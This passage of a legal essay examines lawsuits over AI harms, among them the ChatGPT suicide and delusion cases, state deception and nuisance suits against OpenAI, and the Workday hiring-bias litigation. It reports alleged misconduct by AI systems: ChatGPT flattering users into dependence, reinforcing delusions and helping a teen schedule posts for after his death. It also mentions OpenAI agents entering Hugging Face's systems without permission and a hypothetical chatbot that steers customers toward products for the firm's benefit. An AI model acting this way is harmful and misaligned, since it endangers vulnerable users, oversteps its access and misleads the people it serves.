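More suits against OpenAI followed. By December 2026, 33 of them were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco in a coordinated proceeding called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In October, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) unofficially counted around 80 such suits in the United States, including those brought by states.

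These plaintiffs have less in common than people who took the same painkiller. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of them, describes two adults who say they became psychotic after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another plaintiff says she was harmed by someone else's use of ChatGPT, which reinforced the delusions of a man who was stalking her (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). Lawyers would learn little about the value of the epilepsy case from a test trial over a suicide.

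### What a transcript can prove

A family suing over a suicide has to show that OpenAI was careless or that ChatGPT was defective, and that this contributed to the death of one particular person. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the chain of causation, though they have made exceptions, such as when a defendant's conduct caused an uncontrollable impulse to suicide.

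The timing of a death proves very little about whether ChatGPT caused it. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 900 million users had the same rate, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it caused another 800 deaths, the total would rise by about 1%, which would be nearly impossible to detect. The formula that courts use in drug cases would then put the chance that ChatGPT caused any particular death at about 1%.

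A transcript can separate some of the 800 from the rest because it records what the person told ChatGPT, how ChatGPT replied, and how the conversation changed from day to day. Nothing in the rofecoxib cases could do this, since a pill leaves no record of how it acted on one patient's arteries. According to the Raines' complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If that is right, the flags are important evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI's software had detected the danger while Adam was alive.

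Citing the same log, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both sides can count accurately and still disagree about the cause, because the log doesn't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, has a different kind of evidence. His father's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that when Mathias asked it to schedule posts to appear after his death, it complied. If the log confirms this exchange, it is strong evidence that a safeguard failed, because almost any attentive person would have understood the request. His father also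 points out that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. This is much weaker evidence, because the words could easily come up that often in harmless conversations with a boy reading about Marcus Aurelius.

Habib's family learned little for three months while the Lebanese authorities examined his devices. Other families may never get into a relative's account. The suits therefore involve people whose relatives found a transcript, recognized its importance and reached a lawyer, so they can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT contributes to a death.

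OpenAI's lawyers could ask how many other users had similar conversations without coming to harm, and plaintiffs could ask how many were harmed. Answering either question would require a search of the deployment log, even in a suit about one person. Courts can order such a search. In the New York Times's copyright suit, a federal court made OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymized conversations. If one conversation in 2,000 showed signs of suicidal thinking, a random sample of that size would contain about 10,000 of them. Experts could check how often ChatGPT had responded badly, but they still wouldn't know which of the users had died.

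### OpenAI's defences

Focal News reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If Schulman agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims and would have to prove carelessness. This was still a central question in the litigation in December 2026. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected a similar argument in the Character.AI case, at least for claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

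The distinction might matter less than both sides suggest. Kuhl also refused to treat social media as a product, and K.G.M. won on negligence anyway. Strict liability would still help a family that can show ChatGPT behaved dangerously but not what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

In the Raine case, OpenAI also blamed the way Adam used ChatGPT. Its terms required people under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from getting around its safeguards. This argument is reasonable for a determined adult but much less convincing for a 16-year-old whom OpenAI allowed to sign up, especially if its own systems were flagging his messages.

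In other cases, OpenAI says it couldn't have foreseen the harm. A woman sued it in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to use in the stalking case, because the plaintiff says she reported the man and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling".

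Harm can be easier to foresee across all users than for any one of them. OpenAI can honestly say that it didn't know what a particular person would do next, but not that it never expected users at risk of suicide, because it has published its own estimate of how many show signs of suicidal planning. In negligence cases, courts often ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm. For example, a swimming pool operator who fails to provide a lifeguard doesn't escape liability because it couldn't predict which child would drown.

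### States that don't need an injured user

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make people dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. The attorneys general coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical.

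Florida had sued first, on June 1. Its suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued before the eight states did. California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance (KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Fourteen months earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about protecting children (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)).

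A state can win a deception claim without proving an individual injury. It generally has to show that the company made a statement likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. Arizona's consumer fraud law bans deception in sales "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged". Since voters changed California's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice to sue under it, but the attorney general can sue even if no one did.

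If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and had good reason to know otherwise, a state could win without examining any teenager's medical history. Arguments like those about K.G.M.'s home life would be irrelevant. The state would still need evidence that the statement was false or misleading, which could come from company records or a sample of transcripts.

Public nuisance is a broader claim that covers unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or safe streets. The usual remedy is an order to stop the interference and pay for the cleanup. A New Mexico judge accepted the theory against Meta, comparing the company to a polluting factory and ordering it to pay $567 million to reduce the harm to young people in the state, as Insurance Journal reports. This is close to what Smuha had in mind when she recommended environmental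 law as a model. But pollution has established measures, such as the amount of lead in a river, and a court that orders a company to repair harm to children's mental health has to decide how much improvement is enough.

### Turning scale into money

Many consumer-protection laws set a penalty for each violation, so a company with more users can face a larger penalty even if nobody measures those users' injuries. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. Suppose OpenAI made 20 misleading statements about safety, and 2 million people in Florida used ChatGPT for 400 million conversations. The maximum penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted statements, $20 billion if it counted users, and $4 trillion if it counted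 conversations.

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 20 | $200,000 |
| Each user who relied on ChatGPT being safe | 2 million | $20 billion |
| Each conversation | 400 million | $4 trillion |

No court would impose the last figure. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and judges can usually set an amount below the maximum after considering how serious the conduct was and what the company can afford. But nobody can tell from the $10,000 figure whether the law's penalties would be light or ruinous.

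Real cases fall in the middle. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 242,000 communications, such as brochures, and California didn't have to prove that the mesh had injured any women. Meta's civil fines in New Mexico came to about $375 million. The state's law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the fines imply at least 75,000 violations.

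Ordinary damages cover too little of the harm when few injured users sue. Penalties of this kind avoid that problem because they apply to each misleading communication, whether or not anyone notices an injury. A company that doubles its audience roughly doubles the penalties it could face.

But the penalty isn't tied to the size of the harm. A misleading claim about a harmless feature could reach 100 million people, while a dangerous fault that involved no advertising could kill 50. A judge who sets the penalty per violation can correct for this, but only with some evidence of how much harm the conduct did. Producing that evidence requires much of the statistical work that the deception claim avoided.

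A company can also cure deception by disclosing the risk. If OpenAI told every user plainly that long conversations might worsen delusions, it would have a good answer to the charge that it hid the risk, but people with delusions would be no safer unless they heeded the warning. A warning alone would not answer the states' claims about negligence, unfairness and nuisance, but those claims are harder to prove.

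Deception suits could make companies disclose less. The eight states use OpenAI's own admissions about an incident in which its autonomous agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company whose admissions are used against it in eight lawsuits may publish fewer estimates of distress among its users. A judge could reduce this risk by giving credit for prompt and accurate disclosure when setting a penalty.

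### Who gets the help and who gets the money

Private suits can directly compensate the people with the worst injuries. They also force companies to produce documents that no outsider, including the AI Incident Database's editors, would otherwise see. Much of this evidence stays secret if the parties settle before trial, as they did in the Character.AI cases.

Lawyers in such suits normally work for a share of the winnings, so they look for severe injuries, clear transcripts and plaintiffs whom jurors will like. A lonely man of 50 with a history of psychosis may be the kind of user ChatGPT is most likely to harm, but he makes a difficult plaintiff because OpenAI can argue that his illness caused the harm. Someone whom ChatGPT has made slightly more isolated faces Smuha's threshold problem, since no lawyer will spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on experts to recover $2,000.

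A class action can help with some small claims. The day before the eight states sued, a mother filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Her suit and the one over contractors reading chats have a better chance of going forward as class actions than a suit over depression would.

The states' settlement with Meta can reach teenagers who would never sue. If the two-hour limit works, it will help a girl who loses an hour of sleep to Instagram every night, even if she never receives a diagnosis. It may also restrict many teenagers whom Instagram wasn't harming, including some who use it to talk to their only friends. Because the states negotiated the limits, they didn't have to prove at trial that the benefits would outweigh this harm. The auditor's findings should provide some evidence of whether they do, particularly if the auditor compares teenagers' sleep and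 total screen time before and after the limits take effect, and not just their time on Meta's apps.

The money goes to governments. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. The settlement earmarks a significant part of that for preventing or treating harms to young people from social media, but the state's legislature and governor will decide how to spend it. Minnesota set an encouraging precedent when its legislature devoted the state's entire $60.5 million settlement with the e-cigarette maker Juul to fighting young people's addiction to tobacco and nicotine. The tobacco settlements of the 1990s are a worse precedent, because in recent years states have spent only about 3% of their revenue from tobacco settlements and taxes on preventing smoking or helping people quit.

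Returning money to users would be awkward even if the states wanted to. Instagram is free, so there is no price to refund. If the states divided Meta's minimum payment equally among the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, each would get about $580, whether or not they had used Instagram. The states could instead put a tenth of the payment, $1.22 billion, into a fund like the Vioxx one. With 10,000 successful claimants, the average payment would be $122,000. The claimants would avoid years of litigation and having to argue about their parents in front of a jury, though some would receive money for illnesses that Instagram hadn't caused.

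## Hiring software and proof by group statistics

Rejected job applicants usually get a short email that gives no reasons. If screening software marked them down because of their age, they couldn't tell, because this bias appears only when someone compares groups, as does the racial bias in the health scores that Lu cites. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco, is testing whether such a comparison can support a claim by thousands or even millions of people at once.

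### A hundred rejections

Workday sells personnel software that two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies reportedly use. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

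His record is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that people submitted about 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. At those odds, an applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. If the jobs were more competitive and the odds were 2% per application, the chance would be 13%. With so many applicants, plenty of people must have had such a run without any discrimination. The midnight rejection suggests that software made the decision, but software can reject people for good reasons, such as not having a required license.

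### Disparate impact

Mobley doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage. The plaintiff has to show the disadvantage, identify the practice, and show that the practice caused it.

Suppose a tool screens 5,000 applicants under 40 and 5,000 who are 40 or over, and the two groups are equally well qualified.

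| | Applicants | Recommended | Not recommended | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 40 and over | 5,000 | 750 | 4,250 | 15% |

The older group's selection rate is 75% of the younger group's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 80% as a rough sign of disparate impact, though they cover race, sex and ethnicity, not age. Chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a billion. With only 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce the same gap about one time in three, so a single employer might never notice a bias that is obvious across all the vendor's customers.

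Pooling data from many employers can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist for any single job. Suppose one job attracts 800 younger and 200 older applicants, and the tool recommends 40% of each group. Another attracts 200 younger and 800 older applicants, and the tool recommends 10% of each. The rates are equal for each job, but overall the tool recommends 34% of the younger applicants and only 16% of the older ones. A sound study therefore has to compare people who applied for the same job before combining the results, much as Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same city.

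A gap between groups isn't always unlawful. Under the federal age discrimination law, a defendant can still win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### Which 250 people?

If the tool in the example had recommended older applicants at the younger group's rate, it would have recommended 1,000 of them instead of 750, so older applicants lost 250 recommendations to the bias. But the tool didn't recommend 4,250 older applicants, and 4,000 of those wouldn't have been recommended even at the younger group's rate. The probability that the bias made the difference for any one of the 4,250 is about 6%, far below the 50% that the doubling rule in the Vioxx cases is meant to ensure.

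An expert might not be able to find the 250 by running the same applications through an unbiased tool. Rerunning cases can work when there is a right answer. For example, if a hospital's cancer-screening software was carelessly designed, an expert could rerun the old scans through better software and see which patients' tumors it would have caught.

Hiring rarely has a right answer of that kind. Two unbiased tools could each recommend 1,000 of the older applicants but differ on hundreds of them, because one gives more weight to experience and the other to qualifications. An applicant might therefore count as a victim when the biased tool is compared with one unbiased tool but not with the other. This makes the bias a probabilistic wrong. The court can know that about 250 people lost a recommendation, though there may be no fact about who they were.

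### The vendor as the employers' agent

Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so Mobley had to show why discrimination law applied to it. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, or else an agent of the employers that used its tools.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the first theory because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that Workday finds employees for employers. She allowed the second. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that Mobley alleged employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. If the second theory didn't cover this, employers could avoid responsibility for hiring decisions by delegating them. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

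She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because the program has no part in deciding whom to hire. Strydom (2026) concludes from this in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that an employer has to answer for the criteria it chooses itself.

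The distinction is reasonable, but it will be hard to apply to software that learns from an employer's workforce. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. If a company has mostly hired young people and a tool learns to prefer applicants who resemble them, the employer's past hiring and the vendor's design have both contributed to the result.

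### The May 2025 order

Mobley then asked to bring the age claims as a collective action, the only kind of group suit the federal age law allows. A collective action includes only people who opt in, while a class action includes everyone affected unless they opt out. Lin granted the request in May 2025 in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

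The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday denied an "employment recommendation". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person. The employer must also have received the result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, that each employer decides which features to turn on, and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin replied that a "low" skills match could count as a denied recommendation, and that the collective already excluded applicants to employers that hadn't turned on the AI. Qualifications would matter in calculating damages, but whether the system disadvantaged older people was the same question for every applicant. Workday also warned that employers had rejected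 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination" didn't justify withholding notice.

Lin also distinguished between two remedies. Applicants who seek an order changing the software need only show that it denied them a chance to compete on equal terms and that they intend to apply through Workday again, not that they would have got the job. To win money, they may have to show that they were qualified. Group statistics can therefore help a great deal in getting a biased tool fixed, even if nobody identifies the 250 people who lost out.

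This was a preliminary decision with a low standard of proof. It allowed the lawyers to notify applicants, and Workday kept the right to challenge the collective once it had more evidence.

### Who has the data?

More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit, roughly one for every 73,000 rejected applications that Workday counted. Many applicants may never have seen the notice, and those who did had until March 7, 2026, to respond, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

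Workday next argued that the age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts agree, but neither has authority over courts in California. Lin ruled for the applicants in March 2026 and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately. A higher court could still reverse her after years of litigation, and the federal age claims would then fail however strong the statistics.

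The applicants have had less success in getting evidence. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts give ownership of the data to the employers. Lin asked for reconsideration of whether Workday still possessed the data, since it is stored on Workday's servers. Strydom writes that the court decided in July that it didn't, because the data is in separate password-protected accounts that Workday isn't free to open. The applicants have subpoenaed employers, but some have told the lawyers to ask Workday.

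Beeler also let Workday withhold its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday didn't waive the privilege by stating in its published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies that use AI in hiring also have lawyers direct their bias testing.

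This is close to what McGregor advises AI companies to do with incident records, and it has the same drawback for victims. But employers have some reason to keep their own figures. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that if an employer doesn't keep data on how its hiring affects different groups, a court or agency may infer that the effect was bad.

Workday told HR Dive that its tools aren't trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That helps against a charge of intentional discrimination but is a weak answer to a disparate impact claim, because other details can stand in for age. When Workday said it couldn't tell how old applicants were, Lin suggested using graduation year or work experience as a substitute, and software can learn from those same details.

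### The class of millions

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class would include people who never heard of the suit, but the federal age law requires people to opt in, so a class for older applicants needs another law, such as California's discrimination statute. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, Lin had ruled in June that the plaintiffs could use that statute even for jobs outside California, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran its AI from California.

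Workday filed its response on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its main arguments. Workday says the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It says two companies built the three challenged features using different data, and that each customer configures them. It also wants Lin to break up the age collective, saying there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined.

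That last argument would be more convincing if applicants could find out whether the AI had scored them, but they can't see which features an employer has turned on. In 2025, Workday confirmed to Lin that it could look up an applicant's skills-match score if the employer agreed.

A more serious problem for the plaintiffs is that their expert didn't analyze age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it. According to Workday, the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Without a measured gap between age groups, the age claim lacks its most important evidence.

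Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This similarity is weak evidence against a modest bias, because most applications fail anyway and the people who gave these accounts had joined a lawsuit about being rejected. In the earlier example, 80% of applicants would go without a recommendation under a fair tool and 85% under the biased one, a difference too small to detect from a few people's experiences.

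Comparing employers could still be a good test. An expert could measure the gap between older and younger applicants at employers that use a feature and at similar employers that don't. If the gap is much larger where the feature is on, the feature is a likely cause. Studying the same employers before and after they turned the feature on would be even better. Both tests require the employers' data.

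Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027.

### One algorithm in place of thousands of managers

The main obstacle to certifying a class is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which women sued for discrimination on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees. Wal-Mart had left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers. The Supreme Court held that the women's claims shared no common question, because one manager might have discriminated while another had not, and nothing connected the managers' reasons for their decisions.

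Legal scholars have pointed out that AI can supply what was missing in *Dukes*. If Wal-Mart had used a single algorithm to decide promotions, an expert could have tested that algorithm once, and the result would have mattered to every woman it ranked. The Supreme Court said in *Dukes* that a biased test given to all applicants could support a class action, and Lin cited that passage in her 2025 order.

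Similar arguments have come up in tenants' lawsuits against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents for tens of millions of homes. The tenants allege that landlords who once set prices separately now collude through the same program. The defendants reply that RealPage only makes recommendations, which each landlord can reject. Workday makes much the same argument about recruiters.

The software's effect on hiring therefore depends on how often recruiters reject its recommendations. If they never interview anyone with a "low" score, the software has in effect made the decision. If they ignore the scores, the software may be biased without keeping anyone from getting a job. But Lin could ask whether each feature disadvantages older applicants without deciding how every recruiter used it, and she could create a separate class for each feature if the answers differ.

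AI can also make people's experiences less alike. A brokerage might replace a brochure that every customer received with a chatbot that gives each customer different answers. Customers who claim that the brochure misled them can all point to the same sentence, but those who used the chatbot may have to prove what it told each of them. Even two customers who asked the same question may have received different advice, because a chatbot's wording is partly random.

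Replacing human brokers with a chatbot doesn't always make a class action harder. Brokers also say different things to different customers, so the chatbot may not add any variety. It may even make a class action easier, because its instructions are the same for everyone and its conversations are on record.

### Suing over the tool instead of the outcome

Lawmakers can make group claims easier by changing who is liable. If a hundred hospitals use the same faulty diagnostic tool, a claim against each hospital depends on how its doctors used the tool, but a claim against the developer can focus on the tool's design, which is the same for every patient. The Colorado legislature took this approach in its 2024 AI law, which as passed required developers of certain systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. However, only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so applicants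 could not bring a class action under it.

Copyright suits show the same advantage. A court may need to examine the novel, the chatbot's reply and the user's prompt to decide whether the reply copies the novel too closely. To decide whether the developer copied the novel to train the model, the court can look at the developer's own records, and the developer may have treated hundreds of thousands of books the same way. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over pirated copies it had downloaded.

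The law can go further and forbid a tool regardless of its results. Massachusetts bans employers from requiring lie detector tests. An applicant to the pharmacy chain CVS alleged that its video interviews broke this law because AI software assessed candidates' honesty. On that theory, everyone who took the interview would have the same claim without having to show that the software misjudged them.

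A similar suit against another hiring company, Eightfold, alleges that it compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, says the suit will test whether AI scores count as consumer reports, which companies have to disclose. If they do, applicants could prove the violation without comparing selection rates.

Rules like these are easy to enforce, but the penalties can be out of proportion to the harm. In the earlier example, 250 people lost a recommendation because of the tool's bias. If the law gave $1,000 to every older applicant the tool scored, the vendor would owe $5 million, or $20,000 for each recommendation lost. That may be right for a tool that nobody should use, but it makes less sense for a useful tool with a small bias, especially if the recruiters it replaced were more biased.

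### Sharing the damages for 1,000 people among 5,000

Another approach is to make the company pay for the harm it did and divide the money among everyone who might be a victim. Suppose a brokerage has a legal duty to act in its customers' interests, but its chatbot favors products that earn the firm more and steers 5,000 customers to a costly one. Experts estimate that an unbiased chatbot would have recommended the product to 4,000 of them anyway, because it suited their needs.

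So about 1,000 customers got bad advice, but nobody can tell which 1,000. An honest chatbot could have recommended the product to a given customer on one occasion and not on another, so running the conversation again wouldn't settle the matter. Each of the 5,000 has a 20% chance of being a victim. If the bad advice cost each victim $1,000, a court could handle the claims in three ways:

| Rule | Each customer receives | The firm pays |
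|---|---|---|
| Pay only those who were more likely than not to be victims | $0 | $0 |
| Pay everyone in full | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Pay everyone in proportion to the probability | $200 | $1 million |

Only the last rule makes the firm pay for exactly the harm it did. Under the first, it could steer 3,999 customers wrongly and pay nothing, because each customer would still have slightly less than a 50% chance of being a victim. Under the second, it would pay five times the harm, which might lead it to withdraw a chatbot that helps most of its customers.

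The law professor David Rosenberg proposed proportional payment in 1984 for people exposed to toxic substances. If a chemical caused 20% of the cancers in a town, the company would pay each patient 20% of their damages, so in total it would pay the full cost of the cancers it caused. The Vioxx settlement used a similar approach, but Merck agreed to it rather than having a court impose it.

The obvious objection is that most of the money goes to people who lost nothing. The 1,000 victims each lose $1,000 and get back $200, while the other 4,000 also receive $200 each. On Cardozo's view, which treats liability as a debt to the person wronged, the firm owes those 4,000 nothing. One reply is that the firm wronged all 5,000 by giving them an adviser that wasn't working for them. But that is a different wrong from losing $1,000, and it might call for a different amount of compensation.

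The result is also sensitive to the baseline. If an honest chatbot would have recommended the product to 4,400 customers instead of 4,000, the number of victims falls from 1,000 to 600, and each customer's share falls from $200 to $120. Because a 10% increase in the baseline cuts the damages by 40%, both sides would hire experts to argue about it.

American courts have mostly resisted proportional damages in mass torts. But in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let women sue several makers of a drug that their mothers had taken during pregnancy, with each company's liability based on its share of the market. Those women could show that the drug had injured them, but not which company had made it. A customer who doesn't know whether the chatbot harmed her is asking a court to go further than the court did in *Sindell*.

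Even so, proportional payment seems better than letting the firm keep the money, provided the estimate of total harm is sound. It fits financial losses best, since $200 is some help to someone who has lost $1,000, but a fifth of the damages would be a poor remedy for someone with cancer.

In the hiring example, each applicant's share would be small. Suppose one in ten recommendations leads to a job, and losing the job costs an applicant $20,000. The 250 lost recommendations would be worth $500,000, or about $118 for each of the 4,250 older applicants who weren't recommended, so such a claim is practical only if they bring it as a group.

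### Authors who matter only together

The brokerage example has 1,000 victims whom nobody can identify. An aggregate wrong is harder for the law to handle, because there may be no individual who has a claim even if all the facts are known.

Legal scholars illustrate this with a hypothetical group of authors who have each written one unsuccessful book. A company unlawfully trains a language model on all their books, and the authors demand the profits it made from their work. The company can show each author that the model would have worked just as well without their book, so that book added nothing to its profits. But if it had left out all the books, the model would have been too poor to sell.

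Suppose there are 10,000 authors and the company made a $100 million profit. If the court considers the authors one at a time, it will award each of them nothing. If it considers them together, they account for all of the profit, and an equal split would give each author $10,000.

The second answer is more convincing, for much the same reason that Parfit's torturers can't excuse themselves by saying that no single press of the button made a noticeable difference. But the model may have needed its engineers, computers and other training data just as much as it needed these books. If everyone who contributed claimed all the profit because the model would have failed without their part, the company would owe several times what it earned, so a court would have to divide the profit among them.

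This example also involves individual wrongs, since the company unlawfully copied each author's book. Only the profit depends on the group. Privacy may provide clearer cases of purely aggregate wrongs. A company might be able to use a million shopping histories to predict which customers are pregnant or ill, even though one person's history may be worth almost nothing.

Class actions don't generally solve this problem, because they combine claims that class members could in principle bring alone. If no member has a claim, a class action doesn't create one. Judges have some freedom in deciding who should give up unjust profits, so they might accept the argument there. In most other areas, legislators would have to create a new kind of claim.

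### What a group can prove

Even when every member has a claim, courts limit the use of averages to prove it. In *Dukes*, a lower court had approved a plan to examine a sample of the women's claims, apply the share that were valid to the whole class, and multiply the resulting number of claims by the average back pay to get a total. The Supreme Court rejected this as "Trial by Formula", because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend its treatment of each woman individually. Even if the total were about right, many women whom Wal-Mart had treated fairly could still receive back pay.

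The Court was more receptive five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson hadn't kept records of that time, so an expert used 744 video observations to estimate it at 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. The Court allowed the class to use these averages because any worker suing alone could have used them too.

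In a hiring case, the *Tyson* test should let a class use group statistics to show that a tool has a disparate impact, because a single applicant could do so. But it probably wouldn't let the class win full back pay by showing that 6% of rejected older applicants lost a recommendation because of the tool, since an applicant suing alone couldn't win it that way.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) adds another limit. The credit bureau TransUnion wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete injury from the false flag and could recover damages for it in federal court. The other 6,332 could not, because the flag had stayed in TransUnion's files.

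An applicant whose low score never left Workday's system would be in much the same position as those 6,332 people. Lin's definition of the collective avoids this problem by including only applicants whose results the employer received or whom the software rejected automatically. The decision is a greater threat to laws that let everyone on whom a company used a forbidden tool collect damages. Congress or a state can create the right to sue, but federal courts won't award damages to people who suffered no real harm. State courts can set their own rules and may be more generous.

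A company can also try to prevent a class action before anyone is harmed. Many contracts require customers or workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced such clauses since 2011. These clauses matter most when each person's harm is too small to justify an individual claim. A chatbot company can put the clause in its terms of use, but a hiring vendor may find this harder because applicants often have no contract with it. Some employers include a clause in the application form.

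Lawyers have found a partial answer by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. In 2020, a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, which meant paying more than $9 million in fees. But each courier had to come forward, so this doesn't help people who don't know that an algorithm harmed them.

An arbitration clause that a worker signed doesn't prevent a government agency from suing. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law supported Mobley's suit in 2024. According to Mills, a federal memo argued in 2026 that enforcing disparate impact rules contradicts the main civil rights law on employment. If federal agencies follow that view, applicants will have to rely on state governments and private suits like Mobley's.

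## What European and American statutes count as harm

Most AI laws in Europe and the United States define a reportable event. Legislators can choose the unit of accountability in advance, so they could instead require a company to report a total or a rate of harm, even if nobody could prove the harm to any one person in court.

Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000, some 1,800 of them would die by suicide in a year anyway. A new version of the model responds slightly worse to people in despair and contributes to 60 more suicides that year, each after a separate conversation, which raises the total by 3.3%. Chance alone could easily move the total by 40 in either direction, so the company might not notice the rise even if it had every death certificate.

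### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

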